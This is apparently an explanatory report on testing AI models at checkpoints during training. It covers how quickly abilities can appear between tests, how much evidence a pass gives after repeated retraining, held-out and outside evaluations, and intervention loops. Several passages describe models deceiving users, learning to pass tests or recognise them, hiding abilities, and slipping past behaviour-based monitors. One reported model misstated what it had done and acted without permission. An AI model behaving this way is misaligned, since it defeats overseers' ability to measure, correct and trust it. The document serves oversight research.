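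If an ability can appear within a short stretch of training, a test that finds nothing gives limited assurance about the next checkpoint. In Olsson and colleagues' large models, induction heads formed in a window that covered only 1–2% of training. Suppose a dangerous ability developed as quickly, at an unknown point in a run that the developer tested after every 5% of training. There would be a 60–80% chance that no test fell inside the window, in which case the ability would be absent in one test and fully formed in the next.

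In a 100-day run, tests would be five days apart, so an ability that appeared at a random time would exist for an average of two and a half days before the next test began. Running the test and studying the results would add to this delay. The September incident took 15 minutes to detect. Developers therefore need containment and live monitoring that would still work if the model had become more capable since its last test.

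A safety margin helps only if it is larger than the next jump in score. A developer whose scores have never risen by more than 5 points between tests might stop training 10 points below its limit. That would be reasonable for an ability that grows steadily, but the next increase could be larger than any before it. Tests on smaller versions of the model and internal early-warning measures might show that a jump is coming, though researchers have tested few such warnings in advance.

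Testing more often leaves less time for a change in capability to go unnoticed, but it costs more. A developer could use a cheap daily test to decide when to bring in experts, as long as the test's score rises early enough, which the developer can check on previous models.

Even a well-timed test can miss rare behaviour. If a model behaves well in all 300 trials, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, about 10 out of 1,000 agents would misbehave in similar situations. Barez and colleagues describe a method from Jones and colleagues (2025) for forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample. Counting bad answers gives zero if none occur, so the method instead uses the probability that each query will produce a harmful answer. It finds the highest probability in the sample and estimates how that maximum grows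 with the number of queries. The forecasts extended to up to 1,000 times more queries than the sample contained. They apply only to the model tested, so a later checkpoint would need a new sample.

### Passing after repeated attempts

Critics of checkpoint testing object that if a developer tests a model, adjusts the training when it fails, and releases the first checkpoint that passes, every released model will have passed. A pass may mean that training removed the problem, that the model learned to behave well only in the tested situations, or that it can recognise a test.

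Adjusting and retesting a model until it passes can make the pass much weaker evidence of safety, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20% of models have a hidden tendency to deceive users, and a test is passed by 95% of the models without this flaw and 20% of those with it. If each model gets one attempt, about 5% of those that pass will be flawed. Now suppose the developer keeps adjusting and retesting until all the sound models pass, along with 80% of the flawed ones, which have learned to pass the test but still have the tendency. About 17% of the models that pass will then be flawed, close to the original 20%.

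This example assumes that the adjustments never fix the underlying problem. If they fixed half of the flawed models, and 80% of those still flawed learned to pass, about 8% of the models that passed would be flawed. Retesting and retraining can make models safer even as a pass becomes weaker evidence. But the developer sees the same test result whether the adjustments fixed the problem or only taught the model to pass.

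The objection applies mainly to tests of behaviour, where the developer wants a good result. It applies less to tests of dangerous abilities when the developer reports the highest score from any checkpoint, including those without safety training. But it can still apply to these tests if training has taught the model to hide an ability or do badly on the test.

Testing sometimes prevents a release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI decided not to release it. The company hopes to give the same base model more reinforcement learning, so a successor may face some of the same tests. Passing them would be stronger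 evidence if OpenAI also used tests that played no part in the retraining.

Such held-out tests are the most direct way to address the objection. In the example above, 17% of the models that passed after repeated attempts were flawed. If the developer gave those models a new, equally accurate test and allowed only one attempt, about 4% of the models that passed it would be flawed. But if a model fails the held-out test and the developer uses the result to guide further training, the test becomes part of the training process, and the next attempt needs a new one. Held-out tests also help little if the model can recognise tests in general.

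OpenAI's guidelines apply a similar idea to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They recommend hiding this reasoning from automated graders in reinforcement learning. If training punished a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might keep cheating and stop writing about it. Leaving the reasoning out of the grading keeps it more useful as evidence. However, research has found that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives the model, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out.

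Outside evaluators can help because the developer doesn't design their tests and may never see them. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs both tested Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Signatories to the European code commit to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similar to one already judged safe. They also commit not to train on these evaluators' tests without permission. This protects the tests well, but the access comes after release. When an evaluator tests a model before release, the results can still end up guiding development if the developer returns with a new checkpoint after each failure.

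Fixing limits in advance makes it harder for a developer to move them after seeing a score, but it doesn't stop the developer from training the model to pass. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies have to decide beforehand which levels of ability would be unacceptable, which leaves them less discretion near a release. Limits can also change for good reasons. Between two versions of its policy in 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons. It regards the change as a clarification and believes its earlier conclusions would still hold. Outsiders could check that more easily if developers applied both the old and new wording to at least one model.

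Results from earlier checkpoints can help show whether a model that passes its final safety test is hiding a bad tendency. Hiding one takes skill, and earlier checkpoints would probably have been worse at it, so the final pass is more convincing if none of them showed any sign of the tendency. This argument is useful when the tendency would have developed before the ability to hide it, but much weaker when the tendency appeared late in training or appears only in situations that nobody tested.

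Comparing how far failures fall on different tests may also help show whether a fix is general. Suppose a developer makes a change to stop deception, and failures on the tests that guided the change fall from 30% to 2%. If failures on new tests fall from 30% to 4%, the model has probably learned something general, but if they fall only to 27%, it has mostly learned the tests. To let others judge this, developers would have to publish the number of rounds of testing and retraining, which tests guided each change, and how the model did on the rest.

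### The intervention loop

Barez and colleagues outline how developers could use checkpoint results to control a model's training as it happens. The developer monitors an ability, or an internal sign of it, and decides in advance what range is acceptable and how to respond if the model leaves it. The response might be to change the data or go back to an earlier checkpoint. The developer then tests again, immediately and as training continues, in case the ability returns. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but Barez and colleagues know of no published system that carries out the whole loop at scale.

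The closest research example is a fine-tuning study by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025). They found patterns in a model's internal activity, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. Shifts along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlated with changes in its trait. The researchers could limit those changes by adjusting the model's activity during training, and could identify training data likely to cause them. Barez and colleagues consider this an example of every step in the loop, but for character traits during fine-tuning rather than dangerous abilities in a full training run.

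According to Fortune, OpenAI's monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff must then pause the run or evaluation if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This gives OpenAI a monitor, a rule fixed in advance and an intervention. But the alarm responds to a model's behavior, so a model could become much better at cyberattacks without setting it off.

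A loop based on ability scores would need protection against false alarms. If each of 20 tests had a 5% chance of wrongly showing a breach, there would be a 64% chance of at least one unnecessary pause during the run. Requiring an independent second test to confirm each breach would cut the chance of confirming a false alarm during the run to about 5%. A short pause during the second test would keep the model from training further or acting.

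Removing training data can also have side effects. Barez and colleagues cite Borkar and colleagues (2025), who found that deleting some people's personal information from the training data can make a model memorise more of what remains. A developer who removes text about one dangerous subject should also test the model on related subjects.

Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability every week and has set a limit of 40. The scores are 22, 27, 31 and 44, and a second test gives 43, confirming that the model is over the limit. The developer goes back to the checkpoint that scored 31, removes some of the data that seems responsible, and trains for another week. The new score is 33.

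The original run provides a rough control, since it went from 31 to 44 without the change. But the new score could be low because the model has stopped showing an ability it still has. To check, the developer can briefly fine-tune copies of both the new checkpoint and the one that scored 31, using hacking tasks. If the new copy reaches 45 and the old one only 35, the extra week has added ability that the ordinary test didn't reveal. If both reach 35, the change has probably worked so far. The developer still has to repeat the test as training continues, because other data may teach the model the same skill.
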